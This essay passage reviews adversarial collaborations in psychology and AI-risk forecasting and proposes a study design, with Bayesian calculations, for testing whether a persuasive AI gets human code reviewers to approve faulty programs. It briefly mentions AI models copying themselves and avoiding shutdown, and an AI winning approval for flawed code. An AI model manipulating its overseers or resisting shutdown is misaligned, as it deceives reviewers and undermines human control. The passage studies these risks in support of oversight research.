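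Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. With Hertwig's wording, the average was 40 for feminist bank tellers and 25 for bank tellers, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed dropping an unrelated question that the students had also answered, and the error disappeared (22 against 21). Kahneman proposed adding several such questions, and it returned (23 against 14). Nobody had expected the extra questions to matter so much. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that his explanation failed in some conditions, but they still disagreed about the reason. According to FORRT's entry on *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, a 2021 replication again found the error with Linda and no support for the ambiguity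 explanation. It did not find the error with James, a second character for whom the 2001 results had been mixed.

A later dispute, over income and happiness, was resolved more clearly. In 2010, Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income and then levels off between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers reanalysed Killingsworth's data together and found the levelling off only among the least happy 20% of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, happiness in that group stopped rising at about $100,000, while among the happiest people it rose faster beyond that point. Both earlier papers had assumed that the same pattern held for everyone.

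This is the most encouraging case for closed transcripts, because the two sides needed no new participants and only had to look at existing data with each other's question in mind. However, the arrangement was not perfectly balanced. Killingsworth did the analysis himself, and Killingsworth and colleagues note that Deaton took no part and should not be assumed to endorse the conclusions.

The most elaborate attempt compared two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to this. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network of neurons influences itself, and places that network mainly at the back of the brain. In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global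 neuronal workspace*, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out rival predictions endorsed by advocates of both theories, and hoped for "decisive evidence".

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported results from 256 people in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data without the theorists' involvement. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared, but the teams did not find one. Integrated information theory predicted that regions at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while the picture was visible, but they did not. Each theory also made some correct predictions. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and let each side add its own interpretation. Advocates of workspace theory have since published their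 reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*.

Neither side won, but two clear failures are useful. Kahneman thought that researchers unknowingly pick experiments likely to support their views, and that an adversary pushes for ones likely to undermine them. However, insisting on a prediction from every theory can lead to tests of side issues, according to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from another such project. This should be less of a problem in overseer studies, because believers and sceptics disagree about the same number, the rise in wrong approvals.

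The best-known collaboration about AI was a discussion with no experiment. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with outstanding forecasting records, discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments were not what had moved them. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

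They also looked for questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models, would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even the answer to that question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would change their minds, which is a reason to expect more from a joint experiment than from a joint discussion.

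In June 2026 a joint experiment brought two camps closer on why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to list the points in dispute and draft possible experiments, which the researchers then refined. After two preregistered experiments, the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

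Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 of these projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. None said the results favoured the other side. Most thought the work was better than their usual research, and 27 would do it again. But nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the survey leaves out the people with the most reason to complain. Apart from the consciousness projects, every collaboration described here also had Mellers or Philip Tetlock as an author, and both champion the method.

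There doesn't seem to be a published adversarial collaboration on AI persuasion. The closest in the list that Isch and colleagues compiled is a project by Martel and colleagues on whether accuracy prompts (reminders to consider if something is true) work across party lines.

### What a sceptic's silence is worth

An auditor who reads a sample of transcripts may be perfectly competent and still not mind whether she finds anything. A sceptic who has publicly predicted that overseers will hold firm does mind. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that the transcripts contain a flaw serious enough to overturn the result. If the sceptic would find and report such a flaw 80% of the time, and she reports nothing, the chance that there is one falls to

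$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 8\%$$

If the reader is a friendly colleague who would report it only 20% of the time, it falls to 26%.

Believers and sceptics both need full access to the transcripts, because whichever side dislikes the result has a motive to explain it away. If the overseers resist the AI, for example, the believers will look for an excuse. The people who read the transcripts also must not be participants in the study. The AI-box gatekeepers were sceptics who had read every word, but they were also the people being tested.

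The argument depends on that 80%, and several things could lower it. The team might choose mild sceptics. The scholars whom Isch and colleagues surveyed recommend adversaries who are open, calm and friendly. Such people make a project easier to finish, but they may be worse at finding its flaws. If a half-convinced sceptic would report a flaw only 40% of the time, there is still a 20% chance of a flaw when she reports none. Harsher critics may refuse to take part. When Kahneman invited two friends who had attacked his work to collaborate, they declined, and one said that a controversy would be more interesting. The team should therefore publish whom it invited, who declined, and what each member predicted.

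Sceptics can also run out of time. At ten minutes per conversation, the 80 hours that the median sceptic spent on the AI-risk project would cover 480 of the code-reviewer study's 9,600 conversations. Three sceptics could read all 1,600 conversations in which the AI tried to win approval for a faulty program in about 89 hours each, then sample the rest. They would need to be paid. A long project can also make sceptics less critical. Kahneman's adversaries ended up on friendlier terms with him, which he counted as a benefit, and by the end a sceptic is also a co-author who would like the paper to appear. The sceptics should therefore bring in a fresh reader near the end who will not be an author.

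The transcripts might persuade the sceptics themselves, and knowing that the words come from an AI may not protect them much. In the debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than people who thought it was human. This is only a correlation, and agreeing with an opponent might have influenced people's guesses about whether it was an AI. The sceptics would at least know which programs were faulty, so the AI is unlikely to convince them that the code works. More likely, a misleading reply would start to look normal after they had read hundreds of smooth ones, so they should label the replies in random order.

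A confidentiality agreement is the most serious threat, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent sceptic is satisfied or barred from objecting. The team should publish the agreement.

### A design for overseers

The code-reviewer study could divide the work so that neither side can blame the other for a result it dislikes.

| Job | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Believers' side | Three people who have publicly predicted a large effect | They write the persuasive AI's instructions, so they can't blame a null result on a feeble AI |
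| Sceptics' side | Three people who have publicly predicted little or none, including a manager of code reviewers | They write the comparison AI's instructions, so they can't call the comparison unfair |
| Arbiter | Someone both sides choose and neither pays | Records predictions, settles disputes and controls the data |
| Recruitment | An outside laboratory that the arbiter hires | Believers might pick trusting reviewers, and sceptics wary ones |
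| Faulty programs | Each side supplies 50 of the 100 | Separate results show whether the effect depends on who chose the faults |
| Analysis | A statistician who sees the arms only as A and B | She can't favour a side without knowing which arm is which |
| Reading | Both sides, plus the sceptics' late reader | Someone will dislike the result, whatever it is |

The AI's developer supplies the model but belongs to neither side. One believer and one sceptic label the same 300 replies separately, and the team publishes how often they disagreed. If they disagree on a third of the replies, readers should not rely much on any count of manipulative ones. The team could also follow the consciousness project, which used a third of its brain scans to refine the analysis and kept the rest for the test. The two sides would adjust the LLM judge using a third of the transcripts, then keep its settings unchanged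 when using it on the others.

Any member may publish a dissent without the others' permission, up to a length agreed at the start. She may include her own counts, the identifying numbers of the transcripts she objects to, a general description of what is wrong with them, and short quotations that the archive has cleared. She may not identify participants or reproduce whole conversations. The transcript numbers let another approved reader check whether the dissent has any substance. This check matters because a sceptic can also be under pressure to object. When Kahneman wrote a joint paper with Gary Klein, an admirer of expert intuition, both had to overcome objections from their own camps.

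A member who resigns may publish her reasons in the same way, and the report must mention the resignation. No member can stop publication.

### How far each side should move

Suppose the believers predict that the AI will raise wrong approvals by 10 percentage points and the sceptics predict 1.5. They agree that any rise above the midpoint, 5.75 points, counts for the believers. With 80 reviewers per arm, the standard error is about 3.3 points, so such a result is about nine times as likely if the believers are right (roughly 90%) as if the sceptics are (roughly 10%).

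To update, each person converts their probability into odds and multiplies by nine. A believer who starts at 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 36 to 1, or 97%. A sceptic who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which become 9 to 4, or 69%. They still disagree, but both now think the believers are probably right. A second, independent result of the same strength would take the sceptic to 95%.

People who start very far apart can update correctly on the same evidence and end up further apart in percentage points. If evidence were nine times as likely under the worried view as under the sceptical one, it would move the median sceptic in the AI-risk project from 0.1% to 0.9%, and the median worried participant from 25% to 75%. The percentage-point gap is therefore a poor measure of whether a collaboration worked.

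All this assumes that the report is honest. Let *c* be the chance that it would have announced a result for the believers whatever the data showed. The ratio then becomes

$$\frac{0.9(1-c)+c}{0.1(1-c)+c}$$

| Doubt about the report (*c*) | Ratio | Believer ends at | Sceptic ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 97% | 69% |
| 2% | 7.6 | 97% | 66% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 95% | 54% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 93% | 45% |
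| 50% | 1.7 | 87% | 30% |

The doubt hardly affects the believer, who was nearly convinced already, but it determines whether the sceptic ends up above or below 50%. An outside sceptic might put *c* at 20% for a report by believers alone, and at 2% if sceptics she respects had read the transcripts and signed it. These figures are guesses, but lowering *c* from 20% to 2% would raise her final probability from 45% to 66%. Recruiting more overseers can't make up for the doubt, because even if the experiment were infallible, the ratio could never exceed 1/*c*, which is 5 when *c* is 20%.
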